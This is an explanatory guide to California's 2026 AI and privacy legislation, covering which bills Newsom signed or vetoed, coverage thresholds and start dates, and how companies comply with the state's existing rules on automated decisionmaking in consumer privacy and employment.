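# What California's 2026 AI and privacy laws require of companies

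## What the legislature passed and what the governor signed

California's legislature ended its 2026 session on August 31, having passed between two and three dozen bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and privacy, depending on who counts. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed most of them by September 30. The new laws apply to employers, online platforms, chatbot operators, advertisers, health care providers, lawyers, data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) and AI developers. They add to older laws, chiefly the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general law on how businesses handle personal information.

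### How a bill becomes law

A California bill's number begins with AB if the bill started in the Assembly and SB if it started in the Senate. Both houses must pass the same text before the bill, now called an enrolled bill, goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The governor had until September 30 to act on bills passed at the end of the 2026 session.

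Each new law then receives a chapter number in that year's statutes, and companies must follow this chaptered text. New laws generally take effect on January 1 of the next year unless they set another date. For example, SB 1000, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect the day Newsom signed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A law can also set a later operative date, when companies must start meeting a particular duty.

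A bill that passed both houses and that the governor did not veto is law even if no one announced a signature, so anyone checking the record can't treat a missing announcement as evidence that the bill failed.

### Why the counts differ

Newsom had 1,160 bills to consider, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). California has no official category for AI bills, so everyone who counted them had to decide which bills to include.

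The figure of eight privacy bills and sixteen AI bills seems to have started with *24 Bills Later, California’s Message for AI Governance and Privacy Compliance* (2026), which the software vendor Truyo published on September 2. It gives no source and names only ten of the 24 bills. *California’s AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching* (2026), from the compliance trainer VinciWorks, repeats the figure and credits it to "one account of the session". It also gives a total of around 30 AI-related bills, which it credits to unnamed "broader counts", and nobody can check either number against a list.

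On September 4, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) listed 26 bills by number in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, classing 19 as AI and seven as privacy. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, also counted 26, but it counted only AI bills, so the matching totals are a coincidence.

Then there is "over twenty". The day after the session ended, Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, reported that more than 20 AI bills had passed. The later claim that Newsom *signed* over twenty AI laws has no clear source and may be an echo of Miller's number. It happens to be about right. Sixteen of the 19 AI bills on Wiley Rein's list appear to have become law. At least five more that the firm left out did too:

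- SB 928, on university faculty
- AB 2148, on public school staff
- a law on AI training at public colleges
- a law requiring that public comments at local government meetings come from real people
- a second amendment to the state's companion-chatbot law

None of these counts works as a compliance checklist. Wiley Rein's list is the most useful because it gives bill numbers, but it omits SB 354, which rewrites California's insurance privacy law, and AB 1864, which requires gene-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

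### What became of each bill

On September 4, all 26 bills on Wiley Rein's list were still awaiting the governor's decision. Newsom signed AB 1709, AB 2246 and SB 1119 on September 10, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). At his first signing ceremony, he approved 13 bills on how children and teenagers use social media and AI, according to CalMatters.

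Newsom signed the two AI auditing laws at about the same time. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that he had signed both by September 15, when the bill on customer-service chatbots was still awaiting his decision. He signed the data-broker bill, AB 883, on September 27 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026*, 2026). He signed most of the workplace, health care and transparency laws on the last day, and his office announced them together in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

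Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) is the best single record of the remaining outcomes. It is a law-firm post, updated on October 14 to show 12 bills signed and one vetoed. In the table below, "inferred" marks an outcome based on a published description of the law rather than on its number.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Automated decisions to discipline or dismiss staff | Signed September 30 |
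| SB 951 | Notice of layoffs that AI causes | Signed September 30 |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed September 30 |
| AB 1883 | Workplace tools that read emotions or neural data | Signed September 30 |
| SB 928 | Replacing California State University faculty with AI | Signed earlier in September |
| AB 2148 | Public school staff must be people | Signed earlier in September |
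| AB 1609 | Customer-service chatbots at large businesses | Signed after September 15 |
| SB 1119 | Children's use of companion chatbots | Signed September 10 |
| SB 867 | Toys containing companion chatbots | Passed; signature or veto unconfirmed |
| AB 2 | Social media platforms' liability for injury to a child | Signed September 10 (inferred) |
| AB 1709 | Addictive features for users under 16 | Signed September 10 |
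| AB 2246 | Replacement for the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Signed September 10 |
| SB 1000 | Disclosures in AI-generated content | Signed September 30 |
| AB 2713 | Provenance data on large online platforms | Signed September 30 (inferred) |
| SB 1050 | Synthetic performers in advertisements | Signed earlier in September |
| SB 1111 | Digital replicas of real people | Signed September 30 (date inferred) |
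| AB 1979 | AI performing licensed clinical work | Signed September 30 |
| SB 503 | Bias in clinical decision support systems | Signed September 30 (inferred) |
| AB 2575 | Health workers' right to override AI | Vetoed (inferred) |
| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | Vetoed (inferred) |
| SB 574 | Lawyers' use of generative AI | Signed September 30 (inferred) |
| SB 813 | Independent organizations that verify AI risk | Signed by September 15 |
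| AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | Signed by September 15 |
| AB 1542 | Sale or sharing of sensitive personal information | Vetoed |
| SB 690 | Private lawsuits over website tracking | Signed in September |
| SB 923 | Wider right to have personal information deleted | Signed in September |
| AB 883 | Data brokers' handling of deletion requests | Signed September 27 |
| AB 2561 | Software that overrides a user's privacy settings | Signed in September |
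| SB 354 | Privacy in the insurance business | Enacted |
| AB 1864 | Screening by gene-synthesis companies | Signed September 30 |

A few of these entries need explaining, because a company could easily get them wrong.

Newsom almost certainly vetoed SB 903 and AB 2575, two union-backed bills for health workers, though this conclusion comes from comparing two versions of a CalMatters story by Khari Johnson. The early version, written during the day on September 30 and preserved by Lost Coast Outpost as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), identified both bills and said Newsom had not yet acted on them. The updated version, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), says he vetoed two union-backed bills that would have protected health care workers. The governor's veto messages would be better proof. The evidence on AB 1979 is stronger,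 because the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed it by number among the bills Newsom signed that day.

CalMatters reported that one of the 13 child-safety bills makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm. This appears to be AB 2, the only bill on Wiley Rein's list whose summary fits that description, though the evidence for this match is weaker than for other bills.

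SB 867 would ban the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots, meaning chatbots designed to meet a user's social needs. The legislature passed it, but Technology Law's list of outcomes does not include it. A bill becomes law if the governor does not act on it, so SB 867 is law unless Newsom vetoed it. A toy maker would need to check the bill's history on the legislature's website before planning its 2027 products. The status of AB 2564 is also unconfirmed. Some people have reported it as a bill on surveillance pricing (setting prices from a shopper's personal data), but it is on neither Wiley Rein's list of passed bills nor Technology Law's list of outcomes, so those reports are not enough to base a compliance plan on.

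WilmerHale misprinted AB 2246 as "AB 226", and Tobey and colleagues misprinted AB 1883 as "AB 1833", which may confuse readers who search by bill number.

AB 1542 is the vetoed bill that companies are most likely to mistake for law. It would have amended the CCPA to stop businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information with third parties unless the consumer directed it. Many September alerts featured it prominently. Truyo warned that nothing was law yet but described default sharing of sensitive data as "effectively off the table". Because the governor vetoed the bill, the existing CCPA rules on such data still apply.

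### Rules for particular uses

California did not pass a general AI law; its statutes mostly regulate specific things companies do with AI, such as firing someone, talking to a customer, diagnosing a patient or advertising a product. Miller described the package on the first day as a set of restrictions for particular sectors, and that was still true after the governor signed the bills.

One company can owe duties under several laws at once. For example, a large private hospital group's customer-service chatbot may fall under AB 1609, its diagnostic software under AB 1979 and SB 503, the system that scores its staff under SB 947, and an AI-generated presenter in its advertisements under SB 1050. Each law has its own definitions and coverage threshold. As VinciWorks also noted, complying with one does not establish compliance with the others.

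Two groups of laws fit the pattern less well, though neither comes close to a general code. SB 1000 and AB 2713 deal with AI-generated content in any industry. The audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who assess AI systems rather than with a particular use of those systems.

Newsom signed an executive order on September 30 that his office described as defining artificial intelligence. According to the office, the order declares that the technology's name in California is "Artificial Intelligence". Companies should take their definitions from each statute.

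### Who pressed for the package, and who against

Organized labor pushed hardest for AI legislation. Newsom vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025, including SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947. In February 2026 the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, joined state labor leaders in telling him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president, as he is widely expected to in 2028. The unions then got nine AI bills through the legislature. The bills' sponsors included the California Labor Federation, the Teamsters, the California Nurses Association, the Communications Workers of America and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

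Johnson reported that Newsom signed seven of the nine bills. Six of these are probably SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331, AB 1883, AB 1979 and AB 1609, all of which the California Federation of Labor Unions credited to sponsors from that group. The seventh is most likely one of the two bills on synthetic performers and digital replicas. The two health care bills failed.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947. It argued that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance hard for employers, as quoted by WilmerHale. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, who is not a neutral source, complained of a massive, multimillion-dollar corporate lobbying campaign.

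The legislature narrowed SB 947 before passing it. The bill lost an appeals process for workers, a right to sue employers to make them comply, and its coverage of contractors, according to the early version of Johnson's story in Lost Coast Outpost. An employer relying on a summary written in the spring could therefore be preparing for duties that are not in the law. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the state labor federation, said "it should be a stronger bill" but supported it.

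Labor had allies at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) counted SB 947 and AB 1883 among the session's victories but warned of alarming developments for privacy elsewhere. Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that employers had until then faced "literally no rules of the road" on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. That is slightly overstated, since other states already have workplace surveillance laws, as Tobey and colleagues point out.

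Only some of the new laws are the first of their kind in the nation, though the governor's office and the unions both described them that way. Tobey and colleagues know of no other state that bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss people, but New York already had a law on synthetic performers. Newsom's office called the audit laws the country's first standards for independent AI audits, as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but WilmerHale counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

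Gonzalez said after the signings that the unions still had work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare". SB 947 became law a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, so health care companies could see AB 2575 and SB 903 return too. Any new version would go to a new governor.

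## Working out which laws apply to a company and from when

The quickest way for a company to find out which of the new laws apply to it is to start with its own systems and look for the bills that cover them. A company that starts from a law firm's list of bills can easily miss a law whose title sounds irrelevant.

### The sorting procedure

1. List every AI system and every flow of personal information that touches people in California. Those people include customers, website visitors, employees, patients and anyone who sees an advertisement. The list should include software that the company buys or rents, and AI features inside larger products, such as a scheduling program that also scores staff. Some entries will involve no AI at all: AB 1331 restricts any surveillance tool in a workplace bathroom, and SB 923 covers requests to delete personal information of every kind.
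2. Write the company's role beside each entry. It may be an employer, a developer (the company that builds an AI system), a deployer (the company that puts it to use), an online platform, an advertiser, an insurer, a health care provider or a data broker. One system can give a company two roles, as when a firm builds its own software for scoring staff.
3. For each law that matches a role, test the company's size and audience against any threshold.
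4. Check the exemptions and the start date.

Few of the laws have a threshold, and the thresholds measure different things. AB 1609, on customer-service chatbots, covers a business with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). A company with $600 million in national revenue therefore meets the threshold even if only $2 million of it comes from California. The text has no rule on which year's revenue to use or whether to include parent and sister companies, so a company close to $500 million would be wise to assume that the law applies.

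SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots, also has a $500 million revenue threshold, but only for postponing audits. An operator whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the prior calendar year doesn't have to arrange a child-safety audit before 2032, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). SB 1119's other duties don't depend on revenue.

AB 2713 applies to large online platforms. The text of SB 1000 on CalMatters (2026) defines these as social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. The definition does not limit the count to Californians. Whether SB 951 applies depends on the workplace. The law builds on Cal/WARN, California's layoff-notice law. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) explains that Cal/WARN requires 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff at a "covered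 establishment". Cal/WARN has long defined that as a site with 75 or more employees at some point in the past 12 months.

The exemptions can matter as much as the thresholds. AB 1609 exempts a hospital's communications about care, appointments and billing, which will put much of what a hospital group's chatbot does outside the law. SB 1119 does not cover a chatbot that a company offers only to its own staff. SB 947, which covers automated decisions to discipline or dismiss staff, does not apply where a collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it and meets certain other conditions.

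AB 1609's coverage of business customers is less clear. The law exempts phone and chat lines that a company reserves for other businesses, but a client's employee who uses the ordinary support line may still count as a customer. BSA, a software trade group, opposed the bill partly for this reason. It argued that the exemption should depend on the nature of the interaction, but the enacted text still bases it on the channel.

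### Coverage and start dates

In this table, "January 1, 2027" means that the chaptered text sets no later date. "Default" also means January 1, 2027, but based only on the general rule. "Unconfirmed" means that published summaries do not settle the point. A company should check the chaptered text before relying on a "default" or "unconfirmed" entry.

| Law | Whom it covers | Threshold | Start date |
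|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers, including public bodies and labor contractors | None | July 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | Employers planning a mass layoff, relocation or termination of operations | Cal/WARN covered establishment | Default |
| AB 1331 | Employers | Unconfirmed | Default |
| AB 1883 | Employers | Unconfirmed | Default |
| AB 1609 | Businesses that sell to California residents | Over $500 million gross annual revenue nationally | January 1, 2027 |
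| SB 1119 | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California | None, except for audits | January 1, 2027 for determining age; July 1, 2027 for most duties; January 1, 2029 for first audits of existing chatbots |
| AB 2 | Social media platforms | Unconfirmed | Default |
| AB 1709 | Platforms with addictive features | Unconfirmed | Default |
| AB 2246 | Businesses whose online services children are likely to use | Unconfirmed | Default |
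| SB 1000 | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California | None (formerly over one million monthly users) | September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2713 | Large online platforms | Over two million unique monthly users | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 1050 | Anyone who creates and publishes an advertisement that prominently features a synthetic performer | None | January 1, 2027 |
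| SB 1111 | Anyone who knowingly uses a real person's voice or likeness to sell something | None | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1979 | Specified health care facilities and provider offices | Unconfirmed | Default |
| SB 503 | Developers, and probably deployers, of clinical decision support systems | Unconfirmed | Default |
| SB 574 | Lawyers | Unconfirmed | Default |
| SB 813 | Organizations that verify AI risk | Unconfirmed | Default; state agency must first set requirements |
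| AB 1405 | People and organizations that offer or conduct AI audits | Unconfirmed | Default |
| SB 690 | Companies facing private lawsuits over website tracking | Unconfirmed | Default; also limits some pending claims |
| SB 923 | Businesses under the CCPA | CCPA thresholds | Default |
| AB 883 | Data brokers | Unconfirmed | Default |
| AB 2561 | Makers of operating systems and applications | Unconfirmed | Default |
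| SB 354 | Insurance businesses | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AB 1864 | Makers of gene-synthesis equipment and providers of synthetic genetic material | None | January 1, 2027; some provisions October 13, 2027 |

SB 928 and AB 2148 are left out because they concern public universities and schools, and SB 867, on toys, because its signing remains unconfirmed. The outcomes of AB 2713 and SB 1111 were previously inferred, but the chaptered texts show that Newsom signed both on September 30 (GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026, and *SB 1111*, 2026).

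Summaries of SB 503 disagree about whom it covers. The bill concerns clinical decision support systems, which are software that helps health workers decide on diagnosis or treatment. Tobey and colleagues describe a duty on developers, while Wiley Rein's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* includes deployers as well. A hospital that only buys such software should read the text of SB 503 before deciding that the duty falls only on its vendor.

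SB 1000 and AB 2713 both amend the California AI Transparency Act, an older law whose duties begin in stages. Its core duties began on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. From January 1, 2027, the Act will also apply to any website or app from which a California resident can download a generative AI system's source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this includes free sites. The Act will extend to makers of devices that record photographs, video or sound, such as cameras and phones, on January 1, 2028, according to GovBuddy.

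### Companies based outside California

A company's headquarters is almost never the test. Each law has its own link to the state, and a company in Ohio or Ireland can meet it without opening a California office:

- AB 1609 protects customers whose account address is in California.
- SB 1119 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state.
- SB 1000 applies if the public can reach the generative AI system from within the state. A developer with no California customers and no revenue at all could meet that test.
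- SB 1050 concerns advertisements in media that reach consumers in the state, according to the definitions in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026).
- SB 947 covers anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). It has no clause on where the employer must be. An out-of-state employer should assume that it covers staff who work in California.

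The CCPA, and so SB 923, which amends it, covers for-profit companies that do business in California and handle Californians' personal information (Civil Code section 1798.140). A company must also meet at least one of three conditions: it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million (a figure due for an inflation adjustment in January 2027), it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The CCPA does not define "doing business", so a company that regularly sells to Californians should assume that it does business in the state.

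A company can therefore fall outside the CCPA and still owe duties under the newer laws. For example, an employer that has $10 million in revenue and does not trade in personal data must comply with SB 947 but not with the CCPA regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) writes and enforces. A larger employer may have to follow both. An employer that gives the notices SB 947 requires does not have to give substantially similar notices under other state laws, but it must still give any that CalPrivacy's regulations require.

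### AB 1864 and gene synthesis

AB 1864 applies to very few companies. It covers manufacturers of benchtop machines that make DNA or RNA, and providers that make DNA or RNA to order. It applies to them if they produce in California or if they sell or deliver to a customer there. Companies that only buy DNA or RNA, such as drug developers, have no duties under it.

A covered firm must follow a federal framework for screening customers and orders, and post a public statement that it does so. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) treats every "should" in the framework as a requirement and every "encouraged" as a recommendation. Provisions that the framework dates to October 13, 2026 or later do not take effect under AB 1864 until October 13, 2027.

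The federal framework may no longer be in active use. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1864 noted that a 2025 executive order had not explicitly rescinded the framework, although Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused. This probably doesn't change a company's duties in California, because AB 1864 adopts the September 2024 version, and later federal changes don't apply unless the legislature amends the law.

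### A worked example

Suppose a retailer based in Ohio has $600 million in annual revenue and runs stores in California. It rents a support chatbot from a vendor, uses purchased software to score its staff's performance, and makes some of its advertisements with AI.

AB 1609 covers the chatbot because the retailer's revenue is over $500 million and some of its customers have California addresses. From January 1, 2027, the retailer must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, if they might otherwise be misled, and give them a way to reach a person. If the chatbot only answers customers' questions, it is not a companion chatbot, so SB 1119 does not apply. If the retailer only uses the underlying AI system, SB 1000 applies to the company that built the system rather than to the retailer.

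The scoring software comes under SB 947 from July 1, 2027 if managers use its scores to discipline or dismiss people. If it also judges employees' moods, perhaps from their voices on support calls, AB 1883 applies too. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, AB 1883 defines workplace surveillance tools to include systems and applications that collect employee data or help to collect it, so a feature the retailer never asked for could bring the whole product within the ban. SB 951 becomes relevant if the retailer later replaces a large support team with the chatbot.

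Which law applies to the retailer's advertisements depends on who appears in them. An AI-generated presenter who resembles no real person is a synthetic performer, and SB 1050 requires a disclosure if that presenter is prominent. If the presenter is recognizably a real person, SB 1111 requires that person's consent. An AI-generated background with nobody in it triggers neither law. SB 1050 covers a person who creates an advertisement "and" causes its publication, so there is some doubt about whether it covers the retailer when an agency creates the advertisement. It is safer for the retailer to assume that commissioning the advertisement is enough.

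The retailer is also far above the CCPA's revenue threshold, so SB 923 applies to its customer records.

If the retailer's revenue were $400 million, only AB 1609 would stop applying. The retailer could run its chatbot without offering a human agent within 15 minutes or by appointment. It still could not pass the chatbot off as a person to make a sale, because an older California law on bots forbids that regardless of revenue. Its duties on staff, advertisements and customer data would not change. If its revenue later passed $500 million, AB 1609 would apply with no grace period.

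### Common errors

SB 947, SB 1050 and the AI Transparency Act can all apply to small firms, and the $500 million figure in AB 1609 does not carry over to them. SB 947 has no minimum number of employees. SB 1050 covers even a single shop that puts a synthetic presenter in an online advertisement. Until September 30, 2026, the AI Transparency Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. It now also applies to small AI developers, including one whose publicly accessible image generator has 500 users.

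A company that asks only its engineers for a list of AI systems will miss most of what its human resources and marketing departments license from vendors. SB 947 regulates an employer's use of a system regardless of who built it, and AB 1609 places its duties on the business that serves the customer. Licensing a system can also create a duty. Under SB 1000, a licensee that alters a generative AI system so that it no longer complies may receive a notice from the developer. It must then fix the system or stop using it, and report which it did within 96 hours.

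A company that treats every law as starting on January 1, 2027 will be three months late for SB 1000 and six months early for SB 947. The penalty under SB 1000 is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that did nothing to comply from September 30 through December 31 could owe $465,000 for one continuing breach. The only harm in starting early on SB 947 is spending money sooner than necessary.

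SB 1119 has the most awkward timing. From January 1, 2027, an operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, but those protections don't become operative until July 1. The law also deletes, with no delayed date, an operator's existing duties toward users it knows to be minors. Read alone, SB 1119 leaves a six-month gap between the old protections and the new ones. An operator should keep its current safeguards during that gap, particularly since Newsom signed a second law amending the same companion-chatbot rules.

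## Meeting California's existing rules on automated decisions

Two older sets of California rules apply when software helps make decisions about people, and neither depends on the bills Newsom signed in 2026. CalPrivacy's regulations under the CCPA cover automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), and the employment regulations of the Civil Rights Council, a branch of the state's Civil Rights Department, cover automated decision systems (ADS). A company can avoid the ADMT rules by giving a person real control over the decision, but the ADS rules apply even then.

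### What counts as ADMT

CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which carry CalPrivacy's older initials, define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and computes a result that replaces, or substantially replaces, a person's decision. A business "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Notice, opt-out and access duties apply only if the business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", which means one that provides or denies any of the following:

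- financial or lending services, such as credit, bank accounts, money transfers and installment plans
- housing, unless the decision rests solely on vacancy or on receipt of payment
- education, meaning admission, degrees and certificates, suspension and expulsion
- employment or contract work, including hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal, pay and the assignment of work to employees
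- health care services

Advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision. "Consumer" includes job applicants and staff.

The rules apply only to businesses that meet the CCPA's thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects the revenue threshold to be about $28 million in 2027, though the official figure is not yet out. Banks and hospitals should first check the CCPA's exemptions, which cover much of the data they hold under other privacy laws (Civil Code section 1798.145). The CCPA applies to insurers only for information that the Insurance Code doesn't cover, such as staff records.

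The definition in CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was wider and also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Commenters objected that this could reach spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, and Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. CalPrivacy narrowed the text in May 2025, so earlier summaries may describe duties that were later removed. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, but CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* confirms that the rules still cover ADMT that uses AI.

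### How much human involvement is enough

Human involvement takes a tool outside the ADMT rules only if the reviewer meets all three of these conditions:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyzes that output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

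A manager who understands the scores but can't overrule them doesn't meet the conditions, nor does one who approves a batch of rejections without opening the files. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* rightly warns that nominal review is not enough. A tool that only influences a reviewer who meets all three conditions is not ADMT, however, so the article is too broad when it treats "any system used to influence" hiring or discipline as ADMT.

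The definition does not require a minimum time per case or a log of reviews. A company that relies on human involvement will still want evidence of it, such as training records and a count of how often reviewers overruled the software.

Shortlists are harder to classify. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 files. Nobody has reviewed the other 480, and if the ranking eliminated them, the software probably rejected them without human involvement. The definition has no special rule for shortlists, so it is safer to treat the tool as ADMT.

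A single policy that applies this test to every law would be a mistake, because other laws use different tests. Colorado's ADMT law, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers technology that makes, guides or assists a decision if it materially influences the outcome. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, the tool need not decide anything on its own. SB 947 has its own human-review test for discipline and dismissal.

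### Notice, opt-out and explanation

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give a pre-use notice, at or before the point when it collects the information it plans to process. If it already holds the information for another purpose, it must give the notice before running that information through the tool. The notice must cover:

- the specific purpose ("to make a significant decision" is too vague)
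- the right to opt out, or else the right to appeal or the exception that the business relies on
- the right to an explanation, and the ban on retaliation
- which categories of information affect the output, and how the business uses that output
- how the business will decide about someone who opts out, if it must offer an opt-out

The business may omit trade secrets and some security information when it explains how the tool works. One notice can cover several tools or repeated use of one tool.

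People can opt out unless the business qualifies for one of three exceptions:

- **Human appeal.** The person can appeal to a reviewer who understands the output, considers what the person submits and can overturn the decision. This exception is available for every significant decision.
- **Admission and hiring.** The business uses the tool solely to assess ability to perform in the program or at work. The tool must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate.
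- **Work assignment and pay.** The business uses the tool solely to assign work or set compensation, and the tool meets the same standard.

An employer that uses ADMT to promote, demote, suspend or dismiss people must therefore offer either an opt-out or an appeal. Lenders and landlords that the rules cover must do the same. The hiring exception is also limited, because the regulations exclude a person's interest in unionizing or in finding another job from "performance at work". A screening tool that predicts whether an applicant will soon quit therefore probably falls outside the exception.

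A business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one must be a form linked from the notice. A cookie banner is not enough, and the business can't demand an account or a verified identity. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop, and must tell its vendors to stop within the same period. It must then generally wait 12 months before asking that person to reconsider.

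The business must also explain a decision to the person affected if they ask and it has verified their identity. The explanation must cover the specific purpose of using the tool, the tool's logic, the outcome and how the business used the output. Section 7021 of the regulations sets the deadlines for answering these requests and appeals. If the business used the tool on someone more than four times in 12 months, it may summarize the outputs. A business that qualifies for an opt-out exception must still give notice and explanations. A company that rents its software should therefore find out now whether the vendor can explain an individual result.

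### Risk assessments

A risk assessment is a documented judgment of whether the privacy risks of processing personal information outweigh its benefits. Any of these activities requires one:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information, with an exception for routine payroll and benefits work
- using ADMT for a significant decision
- inferring traits such as performance or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, staff or students
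- inferring such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or place of worship
- using personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions, verifies identity or profiles people physically

A tool can therefore fall outside the ADMT rules and still need a risk assessment. Suppose software continuously tracks warehouse workers and infers their productivity, but a manager who meets the human-involvement test makes every decision. The employer does not have to give a pre-use notice, but it must conduct a risk assessment. The National Law Review calls this kind of observation "extensive profiling". That term does not appear in the final rules because the agency removed it, as CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records.

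The report must describe the purpose of the processing, the information the business will use, how long it will keep each category, who will receive it and the safeguards. For ADMT, it must also explain the tool's logic and output. Staff whose jobs include the processing must take part, and someone who helps decide whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment. A vendor that supplies ADMT trained on personal information must give its business customers the facts they need for their own assessments.

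The stated goal of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The risk-assessment rules don't separately ban a company from going ahead after finding that the risks are greater, but the company would have difficulty defending that decision if CalPrivacy investigated.

Businesses routinely send CalPrivacy the number of assessments and the categories of information involved, rather than the full reports, and an executive attests to the submission under penalty of perjury. If CalPrivacy or the Attorney General demands the full reports, the business must supply them within 30 calendar days. A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 calendar days of a material change. It must keep each assessment until the processing ends or until five years after the assessment was completed, whichever is later.

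### Compliance dates

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Civil Rights Council's ADS rules | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| Risk assessment for processing that began on or after January 1, 2026 | Before the processing begins |
| ADMT notice, opt-out and explanation | January 1, 2027 |
| Risk assessment for processing that began before 2026 and continues | December 31, 2027 |
| First submission to CalPrivacy, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
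| Later submissions | April 1 of the year after the assessment |

Companies are more likely to misread the December 2027 deadline than any other. For example, a company that started a covered activity in March 2026 should have completed its assessment before it started. CalPrivacy's posted text of section 7155 still has a placeholder for the regulations' effective date, but the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) gives the date as January 1, 2026.

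CalPrivacy (2026) opened another rulemaking on December 4, but it concerns opt-out preference signals, which people use to tell businesses not to sell or share their information.

### The employment discrimination rules

The Civil Rights Council's rules interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main law against employment discrimination, which generally covers employers with at least five employees. An automated-decision system (ADS) is any computation that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems*. Ordinary spreadsheets, databases and word processors don't count unless they make such decisions, according to CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*.

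An employer may not use an automated decision system that discriminates on a protected basis such as race, sex or disability. The ban also covers proxies, characteristics closely correlated with a protected one. Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules* gives geography and certain educational histories as possible examples. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes a hiring tool that rejects women because it favors applicants who resemble a mostly male workforce. It also says a puzzle game may be an unlawful medical inquiry if it elicits information about a disability.

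According to Mondaq, the rules also cover disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion disproportionately screens out a protected group. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the Act already allowed such claims and that council members stressed that the rules create no new law.

The rules do not strictly require bias testing, although Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues say they do in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. The clause quoted in Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* makes testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim or defense. The test's quality, scope and recency matter, as does the employer's response to the results. An employer that finds bias and keeps using the tool unchanged may have weakened its defense.

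Employers must keep automated-decision system data for at least four years, including data about individual applicants and employees and data that reflects decisions or outcomes, according to Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025).

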